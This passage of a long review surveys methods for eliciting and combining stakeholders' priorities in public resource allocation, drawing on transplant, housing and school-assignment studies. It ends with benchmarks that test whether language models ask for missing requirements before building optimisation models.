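where ε is an allowance for error. The allowances for all the questions together cannot exceed a fixed budget, Γ. For example, preferring the plan for fewest deaths to the plan for fewest cases would normally show that deaths have at least 50% of the weight. With an allowance of 0.1, it shows only that they have at least 45%. This protects against small slips, but not against a director who clicks the wrong button on an easy question. The analyst also has to set the budget in advance, without knowing how careless people will be.

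The worst-case criterion can be so pessimistic that asking questions has no value. Vayanos and colleagues prove that if an agency can mix its plans freely, no set of questions chosen in advance can raise the value it can guarantee. In the table, the director might weight both outcomes equally. No plan would then be worth more than 0.50, which equal coverage guarantees without any questions. The theorem does not cover the regret version, or a choice from a list of fixed policies that the agency cannot mix.

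Vayanos and colleagues had such a list in mind. In Los Angeles, more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night, and only 22,769 housing units had become available in the previous year. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority used a vulnerability score from 0 to 17 to match people with housing, but it had too few units to follow its guidelines. Black people were returning to homelessness at almost twice the rate of White people. Officials told the researchers that they repeatedly struggled to work out which values a better policy should reflect.

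The researchers generated 25 alternative policies, each a short series of yes-or-no tests that determines a person's chances of getting each type of housing. They estimated each policy's results from the records of 22,165 single adults in 16 communities. Each policy had 17 attributes: one for effectiveness (how many people were still housed after a year), two for how easy it was to understand, and 14 for fairness by race, age and gender.

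They then simulated 50 policymakers. After seven of the 300 possible questions, the regret version always found the policymaker's favourite of the 25 policies if the answers contained no errors. If they did contain errors, the recommended policy was always among the policymaker's top six. These results are impressive, but the simulated policymakers all gave each attribute a fixed weight, as the method assumes, and real officials may not.

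### A trial with real people

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested the worst-case version on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined working at a hospital in May 2020 and helping to decide which COVID-19 patients should get critical care beds. They compared 25 policies that ranked patients by age and waiting time. The researchers had used British data to simulate each policy's results, including the life years saved and the survival rate in each age group.

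Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the algorithm and ten chosen at random. Half the participants got the random ones first, and everyone solved unrelated puzzles in between. The researchers used each set of answers to recommend a policy, then asked the participant to choose between the two recommendations.

The researchers recruited 250 people and kept 193 after removing those who had rushed, repeated the survey or given nonsensical answers. In the final question, 94 preferred the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 preferred the one based on random questions. The other 38 were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were the same. The researchers describe this as a 21% advantage, the difference of 33 people divided by the 155 who had a preference.

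The difference is larger than chance would explain, but random questions worked better for about two in five of those 155 people. The simulations had suggested a much stronger effect. The trial also did not test whether either policy was the participant's favourite of the 25. About half the participants said they worked in healthcare, and none was setting a real hospital's policy.

Of the 193 participants, 128 gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave. A committee with such varied priorities would need a way to combine them. *Preference Elicitation and Aggregation to Aid with Patient Triage*, by Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos, extends the method so that the algorithm also chooses whom to ask. The extended method did better than random questioning, but the researchers tested it only on pairs of simulated people.

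### Asking about results instead of patients

The housing and hospital studies used outcome-level questions, which compare the overall results of policies, while OPTN's kidney exercise used decision-level questions. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues argue that decision-level questions confuse means with ends. People who say which of two patients should get a heart help design the allocation rule, but they cannot easily foresee how that rule will affect everyone else on the list. Zilberstein and colleagues would rather ask people what the system should achieve and have a computer search for the rule, which is close to what OPTN's kidney committee ended up doing.

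Each question in the heart study showed two sets of national results, described by six outcomes:

- average life years gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among patients on the waiting list who do not get a transplant
- the proportion of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically harder to match
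- the average distance a heart travels.

In one question, option B offered 0.7 more life years per heart than option A and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it meant 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from distressed communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

The options in the questions did not have to be achievable. Vayanos and colleagues wanted to choose from a fixed list of policies, whereas Zilberstein and colleagues wanted weights that would still be useful when the available policies changed. They assumed that people value results as a weighted sum of outcomes. If the only assumption is that people want more of every good outcome, the number of questions an algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

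Their algorithm has two phases. In the first, it finds a central point in the set of weights that are still possible and asks a question that divides the set at or near that point, so either answer rules out a large part of the set. This narrows the set quickly at first but can stall before the weights are precise.

The second phase finds a person's weights by searching for their favourite among options that all lie at the same distance from zero, because the favourite then points in the same direction as the weights. The algorithm starts with millions of options and discards those that the first phase ruled out. It then takes a small random sample of the rest, asks the person enough questions to sort the sample from best to worst, and uses that order to eliminate other options without asking about them. On average, each round removes at least half of the remaining options. If the answers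 contain no errors, the final weights are guaranteed to be within a chosen distance of the true ones.

The researchers invited members of academic communities to take part, and the 26 who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions each (range 17 to 74). They then answered ten more questions, chosen at random, so the researchers could check the weights. Each person's weights predicted 75.8% of these answers on average, or 80.0% without the "too close to call" answers. Many of the errors were small, and agreement rose to 91.2% when the researchers also accepted predictions that were wrong by no more than 0.1 in value.

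A weighted sum may be too simple to describe what people care about, so the researchers also gave language models the answers and written explanations of 13 participants. The best model predicted 79.2% of those participants' held-out answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. The difference is about four answers out of 130, which is too small to show that the weighted sum is better, but the result gives no reason to replace it with a language model.

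### What the heart policy achieved

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 people's weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts accordingly, using American records from January to March 2019. They then simulated its decisions for April to December 2019. The current rules sort patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance.

| Outcome | Mean weight | Current rules | New policy |
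|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, harder to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Average distance | 0.04 | 610 miles | 731 miles |

The new policy did better on everything except distance. Its total value was 0.441, compared with 0.308 for the current rules and 0.466 for an ideal allocation made with advance knowledge of which hearts and patients would arrive. The new policy therefore achieved 95% of the best possible value, and the current rules achieved 66%.

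Those two ratios depend on where the scales start. The researchers scored waiting-list survival from 50% upwards. If they had started at 0% and kept the same value for each percentage point, the current rules would have achieved 0.79 of the best value and the new policy 0.97, even though every patient's outcome would have been the same. The new policy closed about 84% of the gap between the current rules and perfect foresight, and that figure does not depend on where the scales start.

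The elicited weights accounted for only part of that gain. A simple rule that ignores the survey and always gives the heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years achieved 0.92 of the best value. By the study's weights and scales, about 90% of the new policy's improvement over the current rules came from life years. The survey mattered more for disadvantaged patients. Compared with the simple rule, the new policy raised the transplant rate from 60.8% to 66.2% for patients from distressed communities, and from 56.2% to 59.5% for patients who are harder to match.

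The simulator estimates the gain in life years with a statistical model, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. The new policy also uses predicted life years to rank patients, so errors in the predictions could make the policy look better than it is. The results come from nine months of 2019 and may not hold for today's patients and hospitals.

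The weights also come from an unusual group. Of the 26 participants, 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. The study does not report how many were patients, donors' relatives or transplant staff. The researchers excluded another 22 people who quit, after 8.3 questions on average. Some may have been busy, but others may have found the trade-offs too hard or objected to making them, and their priorities could differ from those of people willing to answer 40 questions. The figure of 0.66 therefore measures how well the current rules serve the average priorities of these 26 people, not the public's.

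### The case for asking about patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used decision-level questions in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the swaps that produce the most transplants. When several sets of swaps tie for the most transplants, the algorithm needs a way to choose among them.

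The researchers first asked 100 people online to name four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Another 289 people then chose between every pair of eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, light or heavy drinkers before their diagnosis, and either healthy apart from their kidneys or in remission from skin cancer. The healthy 30-year-old light drinker won 94.0% of comparisons. The healthy 70-year-old light drinker won 56.1%, and the 30-year-old heavy drinker in remission won 43.5%.

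Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into weights and used them to break ties in simulations. Changing the exact weights made little difference as long as the patients stayed in the same order. But using weights at all greatly changed the chances of being matched for patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would need to involve doctors, patients and policymakers.

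In their first survey, they asked which reasons may count when setting priority. Most participants thought, for example, that race should not. Outcome totals cannot show which reasons a policy uses. Suppose two heart policies have identical results on all six outcomes, but one breaks ties against patients of a particular religion. People answering questions about outcomes could not tell the two policies apart. Designers could add a transplant rate for each religion, but they would have to think of every such group in advance. Equal rates would not guarantee equal treatment either, since a policy could discriminate against a group in one hospital and favour it in another.

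Some claims also depend on what a person has done or been promised. OPTN's participants ranked past organ donors fairly high, perhaps because they thought the system owed those people something, whether or not giving them priority improved overall outcomes. Decision-level questions can reveal this kind of judgement, and a nurse or patient can probably imagine an individual decision more easily than a change in national survival rates. The answers can also lead to a rule that an agency can explain to someone it refuses. The heart study's neural network would be much harder to explain, although outcome-level questions can also help choose between simple policies, as in the housing study.

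Other fairness rules are hard to express one case at a time. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the examples of proportionality, egalitarianism and equal treatment, whose implications for one case depend on what happens in others. Someone who wants each district to receive courses in proportion to its eligible population cannot say whether the next course should go to A or C without knowing where the others went. If the survey requires an answer, the algorithm may infer a preference for one district that the person does not have. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from case-by-case comparisons. An outcome-level question can capture the preference for proportional shares if one of the outcomes is the gap in coverage between districts.

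Forced choices also hide the difference between people who are torn and people who don't care. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. The heart study's "too close to call" option partly allows this, but the algorithm treats that answer as a sign that the two options have nearly equal value, and a participant who finds the choice agonising may mean something quite different.

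An agency can use both kinds of question. Outcome-level questions are better suited to setting weights, while decision-level questions can identify characteristics that the formula must not use and promises that the agency must keep, which the analyst can add as constraints. The analyst can also check the answers to one kind against the answers to the other. In the running example, moving 100 courses from A to C averts one more death but ten fewer cases. If the director says that one death outweighs ten cases but would still send those courses to A, either something other than the two totals matters to the director or the director has misunderstood one of the questions. The analyst should find out which before running the solver.

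## How reliable are stakeholders' answers, and whose should count?

An analyst who turns answers into weights usually assumes that people already have priorities and report them honestly. But the director might answer differently next week, or might have had no view until the analyst asked. A hospital manager might slant an answer to help the hospital. Even if everyone is sincere and consistent, the agency still has to combine conflicting answers.

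### Would people give the same answer next week?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, in a different order so that people were less likely to recognise them. Three were meant to be easy and three hard. In one hard pair, one patient would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, while the other would gain 20 years and had no dependents.

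The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but based their results on the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions. At most 1% of answers differed from the person's usual choice in the easy pairs, compared with 10% to 14% in the four pairs that divided participants, although the paper's summary gives a range of 10% to 18%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study answered consistently on all six pairs.

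A one-off survey is less reliable than these percentages suggest. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time has a 24% chance of giving different answers on two separate days (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. They were least consistent when their own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. This is a problem for analysts, who learn the most about someone's exact priorities from close calls. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the two patients, even if the person making it is nearly indifferent.

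They conclude that a single survey can be good enough when the answer is clear or when 80% to 90% consistency is acceptable, but that policies on grave matters should not rest on studies that never check whether answers change. The health agency's director, who put λ at 50 or more, could give quite different answers without affecting anyone, because the allocation changes only when λ is around 10. A director whose λ seemed to be about 10 should be asked again on another day. If each answer had an independent 86% chance of matching the director's usual view, the majority of three answers would match it about 95% of the time.

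Repeating the question helps less if the director's view has really changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of the same kind, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual choice in about 6% to 20% of answers. Roughly the most consistent half tended to rely on fewer patient characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or working out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. An analyst could show people their conflicting answers and ask them to explain the change.

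### Reasons that a weighted sum leaves out

Even perfectly stable choices may not fit a simple weighted sum, which gives each additional child or year of waiting the same weight. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public while they made similar choices about kidneys. Half reasoned in ways that such a sum cannot represent. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because they thought the suffering of one child who loses a parent was already so great that they did not want to weigh it against the suffering of two. Others cared about waiting time only after about five years, having heard that people on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average.

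Some characteristics mattered only in combination. Two people said that a patient's children should count only if the children, or the patient, were young. Others ignored small differences and based their decisions on the larger ones.

People can also give the same answer for different reasons. Some participants held heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they blamed the patient for the illness. Both groups would give the same answer in a survey, but they might disagree about a patient who had stopped drinking years ago. If the analyst records only a weight on drinking, nobody can tell from it what priority that patient should get.

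Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then began using it as a sign of quality of life. Most said that assigning weights resembled how they thought, but they could give only rough ones.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and people may invent tidy explanations for choices they made by instinct. Still, the interviews suggest that asking people for their reasons as well as their choices is an easy precaution. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) proposes models that learn a rule for each characteristic before comparing patients. On kidney choices, these models predicted people's answers at least about as well as other methods did.

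### Can a question create a preference?

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering, so that the form of the question influences the result. In an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, in which each chip was worth 25 cents:

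- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5.

Each bet gains nine chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the second. Of those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher, so they asked more for the bet they had just turned down.

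People probably focus more on the amounts of money when asked for a price, and more on the chances of winning when asked to choose. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by repeating the experiment with better incentives and other controls, but they got the same result. Other researchers eventually made the reversals disappear, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A public official who sets priorities gets nothing comparable, so the director will never be shown that λ should have been 30.

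Allocation surveys are open to the same problem. In another of Slovic's experiments, people adjusted two options until they seemed equally good. When later asked to choose between them, they tended to pick the one that was better on the attribute they considered more important. A director might therefore say that 10 deaths are as bad as 500 cases, which makes λ 50, yet almost always choose to prevent the deaths when offered that exact trade. A choice experiment would then produce a higher λ than a person trade-off. The analyst should ask in both ways and, if the answers conflict, tell the director instead of quietly averaging them.

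If people construct their preferences, the analyst cannot uncover them just by using a more precise instrument. It then matters more that people get good information, time to think and a chance to hear other views before they answer.

### Answers that serve the person who gives them

Many of the people who took part in OPTN's public exercise on kidneys worked at hospitals that the weights would affect. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that such people have reasons to distort their answers. A small rural transplant centre would benefit if hearts travelled further, and an urban centre if they stayed close to the donor. Centres can also argue over which outcomes to count. A centre whose patients do well in the first year but less well by the fifth would prefer the policy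 to use one-year survival.

Suppose five centres each propose a weight out of 100 for being near the donor, and OPTN uses the mean. Four propose 5, 10, 10 and 15. The fifth, in a large city, thinks the weight should be 20. If it proposes 20, the mean will be 12, but if it proposes 60, the mean will be the 20 it wants.

The median would be 10 in both cases. With the median, nobody can gain by exaggerating if everyone wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure. This does not extend to voting in general. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule that can choose among three or more options sometimes rewards an insincere vote, unless one voter decides everything. Their theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order and that the rule does not use chance.

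Having many participants also limits how much one person can distort the result. If 431 people, the number in OPTN's kidney exercise, each proposed a weight from 0 to 100, no individual could move the mean by more than about 0.23 points. But neither a large number of participants nor using the median protects against a large group with a shared interest, such as the hospital staff who dominated OPTN's exercise. Distortion is also difficult because participants need to know which answer would help them, and the effects of weights on a waiting list are hard to predict. Asking about results instead of weights, as Anagnostides and colleagues recommend, would make distortion harder, although an urban centre could still exaggerate how much it cares about the distance hearts travel.

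The argument that people distort survey answers rests on their incentives, not on observed cases. A survey that gave past living donors a weight of 13.9% has been cited as a possible sign of self-interest, but a sense of debt to donors could explain that equally well. There is stronger evidence that hospitals respond to a rule once it is in force. In 2018, a new US policy gave higher priority to heart patients supported by a particular balloon pump, and the proportion of transplant recipients who had one rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Some doctors may have had good medical reasons for using the pump, or may have been correcting for a rule that underestimated how ill their patients were. Random audits could check whether a patient needed a pump, but not whether a surgeon sincerely believes that distance matters.

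### How the method of combining answers changes the result

Suppose the health agency's board has five members whose sincere values for λ are 2, 4, 5, 20 and 100. The analyst could combine these values using the median, the ordinary mean or the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product).

| Method | Combined λ | Courses for A | Courses for B | Courses for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
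| Geometric mean | 9.56 | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Mean | 26.2 | 0 | 600 | 400 |

Each method leads to a different allocation. The mean gives the most influence to the member who said 100, and it also depends on how the analyst phrases the question. If the analyst instead asked how many deaths are as bad as one case, members with the same values would answer 0.5, 0.25, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. The mean of these answers is 0.202, which corresponds to a λ of 4.95, so A would get everything. The median and the geometric mean give the same allocation for either phrasing.

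The board could vote on the districts instead. Suppose three members rank them A, C, B, while the other two, who care most about general health and then about deaths, rank them C, B, A. A majority puts A first. Under the Borda rule, each member gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. C wins with 7 points, ahead of A with 6 and B with 2, because every member ranks it first or second.

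The Borda rule also has weaknesses. If B withdrew, A would beat C by 3 points to 2. If two of A's supporters insincerely ranked C last, A would win by 6 points to 5. But the rule works well with unreliable answers. *Statistical foundations of virtual democracy* (2019) reports that when one option has a clear lead under the Borda rule, random errors in people's rankings are unlikely to reverse the result. With rules based on pairwise majorities, a reversal can be likely even when the lead looks large.

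Combining the answers also hides how much people disagree. In the hard pair described earlier, 53% of the choices in Boerstler and colleagues' study favoured the patient who would gain 10 years. Reporting only the majority choice would hide the nearly even split and how many people had wavered. A small group with distinct priorities can disappear from the result completely. The agency should publish the range of answers as well as the combined figure.

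### Participants who help to write the formula

At 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving, but can leave needier places with less. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping the charity's staff, food donors, volunteers and recipient organisations design an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go.

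Each participant built a computer model of their own priorities. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings into a recommendation for the staff. People therefore do not have to vote on every delivery. On past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency. Participants felt confident that their models represented their views and considered the algorithm fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions.

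The project shows that people without technical training can shape an allocation algorithm directly. But it involved only about two dozen people at one charity, and the comparison used historical data. Lee and colleagues also found that how people built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed, as research on constructed preferences would predict.

Participants may also care about how the total is shared, and most allocation systems never ask about that. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, let each participant say how much they dislike inequality. Participant i's score is

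vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × (average amount by which others are ahead) − βᵢ × (average amount by which others are behind)

where uᵢ is the participant's own benefit, αᵢ is their dislike of being behind and βᵢ is their dislike of being ahead. The designer maximises the sum of the scores instead of the sum of the benefits.

Suppose two clinics share 19 hours of a nurse's time. Each hour helps 10 patients at the first clinic or 9 at the second. Under the usual objective, the first clinic gets all 19 hours and helps 190 patients. If both clinics set α and β at 0.1, the joint score of that plan is 190 − 19 − 19 = 152. Giving the first clinic 9 hours and the second 10 helps 90 patients at each and scores 180. The total number helped falls by only 5%, but the number helped at the first clinic falls from 190 to 90.

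Shirali and colleagues prove that both effects are general. The share of total benefit lost rises at most in line with people's dislike of inequality, and does not grow with the number of participants. But in the worst case, one participant out of n can be left with only about 1/n of their original benefit. The main analysis assumes honest answers. In the example, though, the second clinic could get its 10 hours by claiming an α of 0.1, even if neither clinic minded inequality.

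### Should stakeholders' preferences decide?

In 2011, San Francisco's school district began assigning children to schools with an algorithm designed to satisfy families' preferences. Parents could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked. The district hoped for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the district voted to replace the system.

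Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, use this case to argue that satisfying preferences can entrench injustice. Some parents did not have time to research schools, and parents without a car could not realistically choose one across the city. Many white, wealthier parents wanted the same few schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the city's schools would have remained heavily segregated. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but its members could not express that by ranking existing schools.

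*Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, 2023) reports similar problems, based on 27 interviews across two school districts. It concludes that the form in which people must state their preferences affects who can take part and what they can ask for, and that individual preferences are a poor way to pursue collective goals such as integration.

The main reply is that if stakeholders do not choose the values in an algorithm, its designers will. Lee and colleagues describe software meant to set Boston's school starting times more fairly. Its developers and the policymakers wanted to reduce racial disparities, but they did not ask families what else mattered to them and overlooked some of those concerns. The city dropped the plan after protests.

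The two sides disagree less than they seem to. San Francisco asked parents what they wanted for their own children, and those answers were unlikely to add up to a fair school system. An agency can instead ask people what the whole system should achieve, as Zilberstein and colleagues did for heart transplants. Even Robertson and Salehi think that combining individual preferences can build trust where people have roughly equal power and resources, though they want more public discussion elsewhere. But asking about the whole system doesn't remove every inequality, because people with spare time and confidence are still more likely to answer.

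Stakeholders' answers should not all count in the same way. A nurse knows better than the public how many courses of treatment a clinic can give, but has no special authority over how many cases of illness are as bad as one death. The people who will receive or be refused treatment have the most at stake, so they should be heard, but their answers should also be checked for self-interest. Some limits, such as laws against discrimination, should hold even if most participants would vote to break them.

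### Procedures that people might accept

When people cannot agree on priorities, they may still agree on a fair way to decide. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed one in the 1990s for organisations that have to limit health care. Under their framework, called accountability for reasonableness, a decision is legitimate if it meets four conditions:

- The organisation publishes the decision and the reasons for it.
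- Fair-minded people could accept those reasons as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
- People can appeal, and the organisation revises decisions in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Somebody enforces the other three conditions.

The health agency could meet the first condition by publishing its formula and explaining why it set λ at 50 or more. The health officer for district C could then challenge the reasons as well as the result.

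Researchers who introduced the framework in Mbarali, a rural district of Tanzania, reported that planning became more open and involved more people. However, late and inadequate funding limited how far the managers could act on the priorities they had agreed on. Philosophers often object that the second condition settles too little. "Prevent the most deaths" and "help the people in the worst health first" are both reasons that fair-minded people could accept as relevant, and the framework does not rank them. It also leaves open who counts as fair-minded. The framework can rule out favouritism and secrecy, but the agency still has to choose between acceptable principles.

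A citizens' jury can help with that choice. Organisers typically recruit 12 to 25 members of the public, who spend several days questioning experts and discussing the issue before making a recommendation. This gives them time and information that survey respondents lack, and it can change their views. Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999) met twice with each of ten small groups of patients in York. At first, about half the participants wanted to give smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs lower priority for health care, but after discussion many no longer did. These were discussion groups rather than full juries, and the study cannot show whether people had found better reasons or had given in to social pressure.

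Juries are also small. In the running example, a fifth of the eligible people live in district C. If the agency picked 15 eligible people at random, there would be a 3.5% chance that none came from C. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have a 46% chance of having no juror. Organisers can reserve places for such groups, but one juror can hardly speak for a whole group. Organisers also choose the question and the witnesses, which gives them considerable influence over the answer.

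Another problem is how much authority to give a jury. NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. In 2006, most of the members who considered the question thought that NICE should sometimes make an exception to save people in immediate danger of dying, even at a high cost. NICE decided against such a rule because the money would have to come from other patients' care. It published this reason, which fair-minded people could accept, but the case shows how little power an advisory jury has. Making the jury's verdict binding would give it more power, but the final decision would then rest with a few dozen unelected people whom nobody can remove.

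## Can language models notice missing information and ask for it?

The health agency's director had an analyst who knew what to ask. Many people now skip the analyst and describe their problem in ordinary words to a language model, which returns a formulation, code to solve it and a recommended plan. If the director typed "use these 1,000 courses where they are most needed", the model could ask what "needed" means, or it could pick a meaning without asking. If it didn't ask, the director would get a plan but might never learn that "needed" could have been interpreted differently.

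Asking for missing information seems to help in other fields. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that performance drops greatly when a request lacks details, and that these drops are hard to reduce without information from the user. Guidelines that made language models seek the missing information raised the success rate by 33 points on a set of incomplete programming tasks and accuracy by 14 points on a mathematics benchmark.

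### A test with hidden requirements

Ge and colleagues built their benchmark, OR-Clarify, by starting with fully described business problems and splitting each one into single facts. They left the setting and all the numbers visible, then hid about half of the remaining facts that could change the formulation. This produced 100 cases with 178 hidden facts, one to five per case.

Of these facts, 75 could change the problem itself, such as whether a delivery route has to end where it began. Another 83, such as whether there is a penalty for unmet demand, would leave the formulation incomplete or materially wrong if they were missing. These 158 count as core facts, and the other 20 are secondary details.

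A simulated user has the hidden facts but reveals them only when asked. The conversation ends when the tested model declares it is ready to build the formulation, or after 20 turns. An automated judge then reads the transcript. The model gets credit for a fact only if it asked about that fact specifically or stated an assumption and checked it. Vague catch-all questions get no credit. The judge also counts assumptions the model made without stating them.

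Each model attempted every case five times. The table gives the results when the models had to offer suggested answers with each question.

| Model | Runs that recovered every core fact | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.9% | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 43.4% | 0.71 | 2.0 |

In open dialogue, where the models phrased their own questions, Opus 4.8 again came first with 58.3%, and the lowest score was 47.2%. The scoring is strict because a run fails if it misses a single core fact, but missing one can be enough to send the courses to the wrong district. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may understate what the best current models can do.

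The form of the question also matters. Each multiple-choice question came with three suggested answers and a fourth option for writing in a correction. In 132 of 1,129 questions (about 12%), none of the suggestions fitted. When the researchers removed the fourth option, the simulated user had to choose the closest answer, and DeepSeek's success rate fell from 50.6% to 44.7%. Similarly, a director who wanted equal coverage would have to choose the closest answer if the only options were cases, deaths and general health.

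### Keeping a list of gaps

Ge and colleagues also developed InterOPT, a method that has a language model keep a running list of missing information. Before each turn, the model searches the conversation for unsettled points in six areas: goals and trade-offs, the decisions to be made, operating limits, timing, how the parts of the problem relate, and which rules are hard or soft. It then adds at most three points to the list. For the health agency, the list might include the meaning of "needed", whether every district must get something, and whether all the courses go out at once.

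The model then drafts three questions, each about an open item, and asks one, giving priority to questions about goals. It then marks that item as asked, whether or not the answer settled anything. It may also stop while items are still open.

All results below are for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers adapted the interview stage of ORPilot, another system for building optimisation models. The interview covers objectives, decisions, constraints and data.

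| Format | Method | Runs that recovered every core fact | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Unaided | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |
| Open dialogue | Unaided | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open dialogue | InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Open dialogue | ORPilot interview | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |

With multiple-choice questions, InterOPT gained 17 percentage points but asked more than four times as many questions. Ten questions is a lot for cases missing fewer than two facts on average, though a busy director might still prefer answering them to getting a wrong plan.

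In open dialogue, the main failure was stopping too early. The model declared itself ready in 98.8% of runs, and the judge found that this was premature in 203 of 500. Asking more questions was not enough to fix this. A simpler version of InterOPT, which asked questions straight from the list without comparing alternatives, averaged 9.5 questions but recovered every core fact in only 50.6% of runs. The ORPilot interview did better with half as many questions, which suggests that a plain checklist of topics may account for much of an interview's success.

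### Asking for missing numbers

OR-Clarify leaves the numbers visible and hides the rules. SAILOR, the system that Sadeghi and colleagues built, deals with missing numbers. It works like this:

1. A language model translates the description into code for a solver and lists the numbers it had to guess.
2. The system checks every number in the code against the description and marks those that do not appear there.
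3. For each guess, it considers values from a hundredth of the guess to a hundred times it, solves the problem again with different values, and measures how much the result changes.
4. It asks the user about the number with the highest score, puts the answer into the code, solves the problem again and repeats the process.

The score for a question is

expected reduction in uncertainty × (0.5 + 0.5s)

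where s, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly the number affects the solution. It combines the change in the best achievable value with other signs, such as shadow prices.

The researchers hid important numbers in problems from seven existing benchmarks and tested the system on 1,723 of them, with GPT-5.3-Codex as the translator. They counted a result as exact if the value of the best plan was within 0.01% of the benchmark's answer. Depending on the benchmark, 5.6% to 34.2% of results were exact when the system kept its initial guesses, compared with 27.0% to 87.6% when it asked questions. It asked an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem.

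Ranking the questions by their effect on the solution made almost no difference. Averaged across the seven benchmarks, 66.4% of results were exact with the ranking and 66.1% without it, and the published software now leaves it off by default. One likely reason is that the system could ask up to 30 questions and usually needed only a few, so their order mattered little. The researchers had also chosen to hide numbers that mattered, so there were few trivial ones to skip. The ranking might be more useful with an official who will answer only two questions.

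Allocation also raises a problem with what the ranking measures. Once the director is sure that λ is at least 50, its exact value cannot change the allocation among the original three districts. But the value of the best plan is 76 + 18λ, which rises from 976 to 1,876 as λ goes from 50 to 100. A system that ranks unknowns by their effect on the plan's value would therefore rank λ highly and keep asking about it.

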